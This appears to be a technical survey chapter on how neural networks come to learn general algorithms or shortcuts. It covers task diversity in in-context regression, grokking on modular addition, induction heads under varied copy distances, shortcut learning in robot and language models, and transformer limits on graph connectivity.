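In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks with eight weights and found that task diversity determines which strategy a transformer learns. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's loss matched that of a predictor that memorizes the training tasks, and it did badly on new tasks. With far more tasks, it matched ridge regression, although memorizing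 would have given a lower training loss.

To locate the change, the researchers gave the transformer more sequences from each task without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made its predictions more like those of the memorizing predictor, while above the threshold it made them more like those of ridge regression. More data per task therefore helped or harmed generalization depending on how varied the tasks were.

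The threshold rose only about fourfold, to roughly 65,000 tasks, when the number of weights per task increased from 8 to 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and extra layers raised it in a small model. Both effects fit the trade-off if weight decay increases the penalty on complexity and a larger network reduces it.

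Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was just memorizing imprecisely. They built a blurred version of the memorizing predictor, which treats each stored task as a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, above the threshold, further training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In their own runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers moved toward both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor at once, but faster toward the memorizing one. They expect that such models would eventually memorize, perhaps after very long training.

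Those runs used a smaller transformer and far fewer tasks than the threshold Raventós and colleagues reported, so they do not establish what happens above 32,768 tasks. The practical difference may be small anyway, because in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula the crossover time goes to infinity as the loss gap approaches zero.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar pattern from the equations of a simplified model. Training loss fell with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but test loss rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

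### When the general algorithm is the simpler solution

Unlike a bag of heuristics, a memorizing predictor is one exact procedure with a table of tasks, and it makes the best possible predictions on those tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues could write it as a short program and measure its size. Nobody did this for the thousands of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. Wurgaft and colleagues leave bags of heuristics to future work and suggest one test case: a language task where a model learns either a bag of heuristics or a grammar.

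The argument therefore applies to shortcuts and heuristics only in its general form, which is that a more complex solution has to lower the loss enough to make up for its complexity. When each input has exactly one correct answer, no other solution can have a lower training loss than the general algorithm, so four cases remain.

| General algorithm's complexity | General algorithm's training loss | Favored early | Favored late | Example of a rival |
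|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler than the rival | Lower | Algorithm | Algorithm | Stored answers, when many training pairs are new |
| Simpler than the rival | Equal | Algorithm | Algorithm | Stored answers, when the training pairs repeat |
| More complex than the rival | Lower | Rival | Algorithm | Digit counting, when some pairs tie in length |
| More complex than the rival | Equal | Rival | Rival | Digit counting, when no pairs tie in length |

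If the two losses are equal, training adds no evidence for either solution, so the choice depends only on their difference in complexity. Simplicity bias then favors the algorithm over a large table of stored answers, but favors digit counting over full comparison. More data from the same source can lead the learner to replace the shortcut only in the third case.

A competing solution can have a lower training loss than the general rule if it uses information that helps only on the training data. The memorizing predictor does this because it encodes which tasks are in the training set. Training then favors the general rule early on, if that rule is simpler, and the competing solution later.

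Marty and colleagues tested both directions of this tradeoff by training a network to tell whether the handwritten digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. In one experiment, the digit's color also predicted the answer, and it was less reliable than the shape but easier to learn. In another, each image carried a watermark that predicted the answer better than the shape did, but the network had to memorize many separate patterns to use it.

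The researchers calculated the training-set size at which each network should switch from one feature to the other. They then trained networks on different amounts of data and shuffled one feature at a time across the test images to see how much accuracy depended on it. As the training set grew, the networks switched from color to shape in the first experiment and from shape to watermark in the second.

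The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the versions tested. With a noisier color cue, the networks switched to shape earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory's candidate models each use a single feature, while a real network can combine several.

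These results imply that a learner may learn a rule that stays accurate on new data only when the training set is of intermediate size. With less data, it keeps a simple shortcut, and more data can make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

### Grokking on modular addition

The table's prediction for early training is wrong for modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts the full lookup table of p² pairs with the single operation that generates it. The operation is simpler, and a network can fit the training pairs perfectly either way, so simplicity bias should favor the operation from the start.

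In the early 2020s, Power and colleagues instead found that small networks memorized the training pairs first. Accuracy on other pairs stayed low long after the networks had fitted the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. They called this sudden late generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later worked out the trigonometric algorithm that networks use for modular addition after grokking.

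*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the late change to weight decay, the training penalty on large weights. Cross-entropy loss falls as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, but more confidence usually requires larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Once the network has both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

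A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer on new examples, so its penalty stays the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that storing each example adds one unit to the memorizing circuit's penalty and that the generalizing circuit has a penalty of 1,000 units. The generalizing circuit then has the lower penalty once the training set exceeds 1,000 examples.

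To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorize. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence, while networks that had learned the trigonometric algorithm did not.

Their account also predicted a reversal they had not seen reported before, which they called ungrokking. They took networks with perfect test accuracy on modular addition with p = 113 and trained them further on only some of the pairs. Below a critical number of pairs, test accuracy fell almost to zero, although nothing in the smaller training set contradicted the algorithm. The strength of weight decay did not affect this critical number.

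Close to the critical number, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at least six ended up generalizing only partly, including one that reached a test accuracy of 83%.

Efficiency explains why the generalizing circuit eventually dominates, but not why it does so late. To explain the delay, Varma and colleagues must also assume that networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. In a simple simulation, giving both circuits the same learning speed removed the delay. They do not explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. Their account is also incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

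### Later explanations of the delay

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. To measure how long memorization alone takes, they also trained the same transformers on random labels with the same information content.

Larger models memorized faster, and memorization time depended mainly on how much of a model's storage the data filled. By the fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes to memorize a dataset that fills 10% of its storage, and about 3,100 passes for one that fills 50%. Generalization also sped up with model size, but less steeply.

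Small models therefore generalized without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize every training pair, while larger models memorized first and generalized later. The size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing was a good but somewhat biased predictor of the size at which grokking began. Larger networks memorized more readily in both the width and the grokking results.

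Song and Ye also extended their formulas to values of p they had not used for fitting. The formulas predicted that above p ≈ 168, no model of any size would consistently memorize first. At p = 197 and p = 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

Other researchers have tried to predict the length of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on 293 runs, that doubling either weight decay or the learning rate roughly halves it. The paper also reports no delay on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. There, the network's weights were larger at the end of training than when it first fitted the data, so weight decay did not favor the later solution over the first. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power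 law to the time at which generalization begins, using 384 combinations of settings.

In the four cases, complexity and loss determine which solution a network should settle on, but learning speed can determine which one it uses first. Speed also matters for shortcuts, because networks learn some features earlier than others.

### What counts as simple

An objection to all these accounts is that "simple" has no single meaning for a neural network. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) calls this a fundamental obstacle to using simplicity bias in practice. It proposes approximating a network's behavior with polynomials and using their degree as the measure of simplicity.

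| Measure | A solution is simple if |
|---|---|
| Compressed program size (Wurgaft and colleagues) | its code and stored data compress to few bits |
| Learning cost (Marty and colleagues) | a network learns it from few examples |
| Size of the weights (Varma and colleagues) | it gives confident answers with small weights |
| Local learning coefficient (Carroll and colleagues) | it uses few effective parameters |
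| Polynomial degree (*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*) | a low-degree polynomial approximates it well |

These measures of complexity can disagree. A very short program can tell whether a whole number is even, but a polynomial needs a high degree to follow the alternation between even and odd over a long range. Researchers can therefore use simplicity to explain almost any result if they choose the measure after seeing it.

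Wurgaft and colleagues ran into this problem in three of their classification maps. With few training tasks, the transformers memorized even though memorizing barely lowered the loss. Storing a few labels must therefore have been easier for them than copying a label from the prompt. But the compressed programs for the memorizing and generalizing predictors were about the same size, so the formula did not predict this preference. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five for these maps, which improved the fit. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, the three maps are weaker evidence than the other 69.

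Marty and colleagues avoid this mismatch by taking their measure from the network itself. They train a network on data in which only one feature predicts the answer, and add up its extra loss until it has learned the feature. The result is specific to the type of network, and the researchers have to know the candidate features in advance. Their predictions about what a network will learn are also based partly on how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature separately.

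A network's design also affects which solutions are simple for it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites evidence that the activation function, which determines how each neuron responds to its input, can strengthen or weaken simplicity bias. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricted a network's architecture to match the symmetries of modular addition, such as a + b = b + a. This greatly shortened the delay before generalization and in some cases removed it, although the task and its general algorithm were the same.

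## How varied training data weakens shortcuts

Varied training data can lead a network to learn a general algorithm even when a shortcut fits every training example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove this in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* for a small transformer that has to copy one token from earlier in a sequence. They also work out roughly how much variety the network needs.

### Two ways to copy a token

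Each sequence in the task contains two copies of a special token called a trigger. The network receives the sequence up to the second trigger and has to output the token that followed the first one. The other tokens are random filler. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. This number is the sequence's distance.

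The table shows a training sequence with a distance of 3 and a test sequence with uneven spacing. The trigger is "!", and the correct answer is q in both.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | k | m | r | ! | q | b | s | d | ! |
| Test sequence | k | ! | q | m | r | b | s | d | ! |

A positional shortcut solves the training sequence. When the second trigger is at position 9, the answer in training is always at position 5. In general, if the second trigger is at position T, the answer is at position (T + 1)/2. On the test sequence, this rule gives r.

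An induction head solves both sequences. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. In-context learning improved sharply at the same time.

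A transformer normally needs at least two attention layers to form an induction head. One layer can label each token with the token before it, and the next can search those labels. Kawata and colleagues studied a single layer, so they included the labels in the input.

Trained language models use positional shortcuts too. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that small Qwen and Llama models became less accurate at arithmetic when researchers shuffled the steps of their written reasoning. Keeping the answer step at the end while shuffling the rest recovered 99% of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 93% for Llama, so the models relied heavily on the answer's position.

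### Why the positional signal spreads out

In Kawata and colleagues' model, training strengthens links in the attention layer. Each link directs the network's attention from one feature of the current token to a feature of earlier tokens. Training on sequences with a distance of 3 strengthens two important links:

- **A positional link** from position 9 to position 5.
- **A content link** from the trigger to any token that directly follows the same trigger.

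Before training, the network spreads its attention evenly over the sequence. If the second trigger is at position T, each position gets 1/T of the attention, and training on the sequence strengthens both links in proportion to 1/T. With a distance of 3, both links therefore have a strength of 1/9.

Now suppose that distances 3 to 8 are equally likely. The second trigger can be at position 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19, and each case needs its own positional link, such as from 9 to 5 or from 11 to 6. Only a sixth of the sequences strengthen any one positional link. But every sequence strengthens the same content link, because the answer always follows the trigger.

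| Distances in training | Strongest positional link | Content link |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.019 | 0.076 |

Only the positional link from the current position applies when the network makes a prediction, so the effects of the positional links are not added together. This calculation leaves out some mixed links, such as one from the trigger to a fixed position, but it shows why varied training data favors the induction head.

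### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarize this competition in the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with distance ℓ, the ratio is

**R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of all values of q(ℓ)/ℓ**

The numerator represents the strongest positional link, and the denominator represents the content link. The formula uses ℓ instead of the position T because T = 2ℓ + 3 is roughly proportional to ℓ.

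If every sequence has a distance of 3, the numerator and denominator are both 1/3, so R = 1. If distances 3 to 8 are equally likely, their equal shares cancel and R = (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27.

The ratio also depends on which distances the data contain. With six equally likely distances, R is 0.41 if they run from 1 to 6, but 0.20 if they run from 10 to 15. Short sequences strengthen their links more, so when the range starts at 1, the shortest distance has an unusually strong positional link. The links are closer in strength when all the distances are long.

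The proof establishes two thresholds for the ratio. Below the lower one, the trained network copies the right token wherever the triggers appear, up to the maximum sequence length. Above the higher one, it fails on some sequences. Both thresholds are of order 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens, but the proof does not give their exact values or cover what happens between them.

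More triggers make the induction head harder to learn because each trigger needs its own content link. With four triggers, only a quarter of the sequences strengthen each link. In the example with distances 3 to 8, this lowers the strength of a content link from 0.076 to 0.019, about as strong as the strongest positional link. The positional links do not get weaker, because the answer's position does not depend on which token is the trigger.

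This also limits how general the learned algorithm is. The network can copy after triggers in new positions, but it has no content link for a token that was never a trigger in training.

### The cheapest sufficient mix of distances

If the threshold is taken to be exactly 1/N, the ratio must be at most 0.25 for four triggers. Equally likely distances starting at 1 would have to extend to 31 to meet this limit, and to 1,674 to meet the limit for eight triggers. If the shortest distance instead equals the number of triggers, distances of 4 to 10 are enough for four triggers and 8 to 20 for eight.

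Computation in attention layers grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the mix of distances that minimizes the average of ℓ² while keeping R at or below 1/N. The solution uses only distances 1 to N and gives each a share proportional to its length.

For four triggers, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for distances 1 to 4. Each probability divided by its distance is 0.1, so no positional link stands out, and R = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

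| Mix of distances for four triggers | Max-sum ratio | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, equally likely | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 to 10, equally likely | 0.23 | 53 |
| 1 to 31, equally likely | 0.25 | 336 |

This mix requires the least compute per sequence, but not necessarily the least for training as a whole. A different mix might need fewer sequences, and Kawata and colleagues note that accounting for this could change which mix is best.

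### Experiments on the copying task

Kawata and colleagues trained the simplified model on 8,192 sequences and tested it on 1,024 with unevenly spaced triggers. They repeated this for many ranges of distances between 3 and 15. The test sequences were no longer than the training ones, so the model failed only if it could not handle the new spacing.

Accuracy on the test sequences tended to rise as the researchers increased the longest training distance. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of distances to succeed, as the theory predicts. When it failed, it often copied the token at the halfway point. It also sometimes copied the token at the position where the answer appears in the shortest training sequences, whatever the length of the test sequence. Both errors became less common as the range widened.

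The researchers then trained a three-layer transformer in a more ordinary way. They trained all the weights together on 32,768 sequences with a single trigger token, using AdamW, a standard optimizer, and did not supply the previous-token labels. More varied distances again improved accuracy on uneven spacing, but the transition was less sharp. They stopped training once accuracy on new sequences with the usual spacing exceeded 90%, so the results do not show whether longer training would have removed the remaining shortcuts.

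The proof covers a much simpler case, with one attention layer and a single large training step for each of its two weight matrices. It therefore shows only which signal is stronger at the start of training, not how the two mechanisms would compete over thousands of smaller steps.

The proof also assumes absolute positions, with a separate input feature for each position, so the network has to learn each link between positions separately. If the halfway point were easy to compute from the position features, the network might learn the shortcut as a single rule. Every distance would then strengthen that rule, and variety might no longer weaken it. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of representing position to future work.

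Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, compared several ways of representing position in eight-layer transformers trained to copy tokens after a delay. The models generalized worst to new delays with RoPE, the standard method in large language models, and usually best with no explicit information about position.

In another experiment, models trained on all delays up to a maximum, which ranged from 5 to 50. Training on more delays improved total accuracy on longer, unseen delays, but the gain grew more slowly than the number of delays. Even the models with the most varied training eventually failed as the delay grew, so they had not learned a copying algorithm that works for any delay.

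Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar limit in a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition (p = 97) written as text. When every training sum started at the same position, the model solved 99% of new sums at that position, but only 0.7% when they started eight characters later.

He then started the training sums anywhere from position 10 to position 70, and added a loss term that penalized different answers to the same sum. Accuracy rose to between 97% and 98% at the tested positions from 16 to 64, but was 6% at position 0 and 8% at position 8. The model could solve new sums within the range of positions it had trained on, but not sums just outside it.

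### Variety that makes the shortcut wrong

The halfway rule is correct for every sequence in Kawata and colleagues' training data, however many distances there are. Adding distances makes the rule harder to learn but does not raise its loss. Adding sequences with uneven spacing would make the rule harder to learn and also raise its loss, because the rule would give wrong answers in training.

Adding more sequences with the same mix of distances doesn't change the max-sum ratio, because the ratio depends only on the share of each distance. The proof covers unlimited training data, so a network trained on a single distance with enough triggers still learns the shortcut however much data it gets.

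Large robot data sets have a similar problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many smaller data sets. In simulation, they told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different data sets with different surroundings. The models appeared to choose the task from the scene and ignore the instruction.

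Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly an irrelevant cue, such as the camera's viewpoint, can reveal the task. Suppose half of a data set shows one task from one viewpoint, and the other half shows a different task from a different viewpoint. The viewpoint then reveals the task completely, so the normalized mutual information between them is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If each half instead has four viewpoints and four tasks in every combination, the value falls to 1/3. Each viewpoint still narrows the eight tasks to four, but no longer identifies the right one. If both halves contained every combination of viewpoint and task, the value would be zero.

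Adding viewpoints to the training data does not weaken shortcuts if each viewpoint still appears with only one task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The model's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also tested a remedy on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then asked it to perform each task from the other viewpoint. It succeeded 20% of the time. When they added recordings of a third task filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75%, and the model stopped choosing the task by viewpoint. The added recordings never showed the original tasks from their missing viewpoints, but they gave the model examples where viewpoint did not determine the task.

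Language models can also learn to ignore instructions that never change. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt told the models to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, their success rate fell to nearly zero.

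The researchers checked whether the models could no longer solve the puzzle or were solving it but answering in the old words. They kept the new instructions but scored the answers as if the old words were still correct. The success rate returned to almost the same level as on the training task, so the models could still find the right moves.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the four words with random ones in every training example and explained their meanings in the prompt. The models could no longer succeed by memorizing the names of the moves, and they became much better at following new instructions. They also stopped succeeding when the researchers scored them by the old words. Varying the words did not fix every kind of shift, since training on written-out reasoning also helped considerably with larger grids and extra boxes.

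A smaller number of counterexamples may weaken a shortcut without removing it. The language model Tülu 3 often adds "I hope it is correct" to answers to two-part math problems, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces the phrase to one part of the model's fine-tuning data. When researchers changed how many two-part problems had the phrase and how many lacked it, the model's use of the phrase changed too. When no fine-tuning examples contained the phrase, the model never used it.

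*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that training on heavily imbalanced data can also stop models from relying on positional shortcuts, so a balanced data set is not always necessary.

### Variety at a fixed amount of data

Larger data sets are often more varied, so researchers have to change variety and volume separately to tell which one helps. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, did this with short commands such as "run twice and jump", which a network had to translate into a list of actions. Each command had two halves, and the test always put one verb in a half where it had never appeared during training.

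The researchers varied how evenly eight verbs were distributed in the other half. They measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if the same verb always appears and 3 bits if all eight are equally likely. Transformers and two other types of network generalized better as entropy rose, even when the number of unique training examples stayed at 6,000. A more even mix of verbs made it easier for the networks to separate each verb's meaning from its place in the command.

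*Only-IF* (2024) reports that models learn to follow new instructions only when the number of distinct instructions in their training data passes a threshold. With the total fixed at one million training examples, models failed to generalize with fewer than 300 distinct instructions but succeeded with more than 1,000. This resembles the task-diversity thresholds for transformers trained on regression.

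Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, lets researchers test variety when data is unlimited. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments. Each is a program that generates endless problems of one type and checks the answers. The problems include sorting lists, multiplying numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles.

Researchers trained four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, keeping the training setup the same. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models did better as the number of training environments increased. A shortage of examples cannot explain the difference, because even a single environment could supply unlimited problems.

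Zeng and colleagues also continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original data raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. This comparison is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model's ability. Neither experiment examined the models' internal computations, so the gains do not establish that the models had replaced shortcuts with general algorithms.

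Varied solutions can matter as well as varied problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on more or less diverse solutions from the same pool and then trained with identical reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, OLMo3-7B solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems after fine-tuning on the more diverse solutions. These problems came from environments that were left out of fine-tuning but included in reinforcement learning. Two Qwen3 models also benefited, with either 50,000 or 200,000 training examples.

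### When variety is costly or insufficient

More variety can slow learning. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained small transformers on 100 facts, each a pair of tokens inserted into random text. They used ten templates for the text and varied how many each fact appeared in. Facts that appeared in more templates took longer to learn, but the models then recalled them better in unfamiliar templates.

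The effect depended on whether the facts' positions differed between templates. If the positions were always the same, the models learned where to put the facts at any level of variety. If the positions differed, models trained with little variety learned this slowly or not at all. With limited training time, an intermediate level of variety worked best, but with enough time the most varied data did. In some cases, no amount of extra training made up for too little variety.

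Training against shortcuts can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text on examples in which a cue pointed to the wrong answer. Training on more types of misleading cue improved accuracy on types absent from training, but lowered it on images without such cues. The models may have learned to rely less on cues that were usually helpful, or learned new shortcuts from the fine-tuning data.

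Varied data also cannot make a network learn an algorithm that would not lower its training loss. Every sequence in Kawata and colleagues' task repeats the trigger and its answer, but ordinary text often contains no such repetition. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer language models on web text and varied how much text the models processed at once. Induction heads did not form when the models processed 16 tokens or fewer at once, probably because such short passages seldom repeat a pair of words.

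A test of this explanation kept the length of the passages the same and varied how many contained repeated pairs. Induction heads became stronger as repetition became more common, and did not form when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair. They also depended on how reliably the first word of a pair predicted the second, because copying lowers the loss only if the same word usually follows again.

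## What happens when training examples exceed what the model can compute

A neural network cannot learn an algorithm it cannot carry out, however varied its training data. If some training examples are too hard for the network's best general method, a heuristic can lower the loss on them, and the network may then use that heuristic on easier examples too. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out when this happens on one task.

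A graph is a set of nodes and edges that join some pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In this task, a transformer receives all the edges of a graph and has to decide whether each pair of nodes is connected.

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of appearing. On new graphs generated the same way, the models almost always got every pair right. The share of graphs they got entirely right fell to nearly zero on two simpler kinds of graph, one made of two separate ten-node chains and the other of two separate ten-node cliques (in a clique, an edge joins every pair of nodes).

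The models had not memorized their training set, which contained a billion of the more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs, each used only once. Tuning the training settings and adding layers did not help.

### Finding connections by multiplying matrices

The general algorithm starts from the adjacency matrix A, which has a row and a column for each node. The entry for two nodes is 1 if an edge joins them or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. In Aᵏ, the entry is the number of k-step walks between the two nodes, including walks that stay at a node for a step, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k edges apart. The table shows this for a chain of four nodes, numbered in order.

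| Pair of nodes | A | A² | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find every connection, the power must be at least the graph's diameter. Ye and colleagues define the diameter as the largest distance between any two connected nodes, where distance is the number of edges on the shortest path.

The analysis uses a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and keeps each layer's output separate from the earlier ones. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so a layer that receives Aᵐ can produce A³ᵐ. The layer first matches nodes whose lists of reachable nodes overlap, which covers distances up to 2m. It then copies the matched node's list, which reaches m edges further. One layer can therefore connect nodes up to 3 edges apart, two layers 9, and L layers 3ᴸ.

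Ye and colleagues also proved that the model can't do better with nonnegative weights, because for any such weights it makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. In the proof, if some layer links nodes in separate parts of a graph, the model makes the same mistake on another graph that has the same number of nodes and also contains a path that is too long. If no layer does so, information can spread at most three times as far with each layer. For two layers, the proof covers graphs with at least 23 nodes.

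The limit also held in experiments that allowed negative weights. Simplified models with two layers were at least 99% accurate only on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers only on pairs up to 27 edges apart. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

The ends of a ten-node chain are exactly nine edges apart, so a two-layer model has enough capacity for the chains on which it failed. It must have failed because of what it learned.

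### Following edges and counting degrees

If the nodes of a graph are numbered differently, the correct answers stay the same apart from the numbering. Ye and colleagues showed that when every layer respects this symmetry and no weight is negative, the weights split into two parts, or channels. One follows edges, and the other counts them. For the part of the first layer that compares rows of the adjacency matrix, the attention score of nodes i and j is

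**score = a × (neighbors that i and j share) + b × (degree of i) × (degree of j)**

A node's degree is its number of edges. Here, each node also counts as its own neighbor, which adds one to its degree. Training determines a and b, the strengths of the two channels.

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Shared neighbors | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent, in the middle of a chain | Yes | 2 | 9 |
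| In the middle of two separate chains | No | 0 | 9 |
| In the same ten-node clique | Yes | 10 | 100 |
| In two separate ten-node cliques | No | 0 | 100 |

Degree counting is a reasonable heuristic on random graphs, where nodes with many edges are likely to belong to the same large group. But it does not distinguish one chain or clique from another, as the last column shows. With enough layers, the edge-following channel computes the matrix powers and gives the right answer.

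The weights of trained models came close to this two-part form, although the researchers did not impose it.

### Why distant pairs reward degree counting

Strengthening the degree-counting channel raises the scores of connected and disconnected pairs alike. In the loss that Ye and colleagues analyzed, a small rise in a disconnected pair's score increases the loss by the same amount whatever probability q the model already gives to the pair being connected. The same rise for a connected pair reduces the loss by (1 − q)/q times that amount.

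When q is 0.99, this reward is only about 0.01, so pairs the model already recognizes do little to push it toward counting degrees. When q is 0.01, the reward is 99, enough to offset the penalty from 99 disconnected pairs whose scores rise by the same amount.

The edge-following channel can raise q only for pairs within its reach. Connected pairs that are farther apart get no score from it, so training on them keeps pushing the model toward degree counting. If the training graphs contain many such pairs, the degree-counting channel grows. If they contain none, that push fades as the model learns the connected pairs, and the penalty from disconnected pairs can then reduce the degree-counting channel's strength to zero.

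Early in training, even nearby pairs have a low q, so both channels grow. In an experiment with a one-layer model, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps.

Ye and colleagues summarize the result in terms of whole graphs: connected graphs with a diameter above the limit promote degree counting, and disconnected graphs within the limit suppress it. This summary does not quite fit their main experiment, because the 20-node random graphs have on average about four nodes without edges, so nearly all of them are disconnected. Many of these graphs would both promote and suppress degree counting, and the outcome depends on the net effect over all node pairs. In the proof, Ye and colleagues assume that the suppressing effect is stronger, and they do not calculate how many distant pairs would reverse this.

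### Training within the model's capacity

The theory suggests removing the training graphs that are too hard for the model. Ye and colleagues trained the same standard two-layer transformer only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The transformer then generalized to the separate chains and also did better on the separate cliques. In a simplified one-layer model, a similar restriction raised the edge-following channel's share of the weights, measured by their squared size, to nearly 100%.

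Removing too many graphs also did harm. The researchers trained one-layer models, which have a diameter limit of 3, on eight-node graphs and varied the maximum diameter of those graphs.

| Largest diameter in training | Result on separate chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | Solved the shorter chains but not the longer ones |
| 3 | Best overall |
| 4 | Struggled with both |

With a maximum of 2, the model never had to use its full reach, but with a maximum of 4, some pairs were beyond it. A few graphs that were too hard did no damage, however. Models trained with different shares of these graphs still solved the separate chains perfectly as long as the edge-following channel made up more than about 90% of the weights.

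The theory is worse at explaining why deeper models failed. A three-layer model can connect nodes 27 edges apart, and no path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19 edges, so none of the training graphs exceeded its capacity. Ye and colleagues point instead to a lack of graphs at the model's limit, and conclude that adding layers is not enough to produce an algorithm. But the test chains required connecting nodes only nine edges apart, so it is unclear why a deeper model would need training examples near 27.

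### Connectivity on a single memorized graph

One kind of graph can also be harder for transformers than another for reasons unrelated to depth. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer models on one fixed graph at a time. The model learned from pairs of nodes labeled by whether a path led from the first to the second, without ever receiving the edges, and was then tested on pairs left out of training.

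The models became nearly perfect at determining whether a path led from one node to another on a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, where every edge pointed toward a higher row or column number. On this grid, a path exists exactly when neither coordinate of the second node is lower than that of the first, so the models only had to learn two coordinates for each node.

When the nodes were divided into ten separate chains, accuracy was about 60% with 50 nodes in total, about 80% with 100, and close to 100% with 200 or more. Making the model larger did not help with 50 or 100 nodes.

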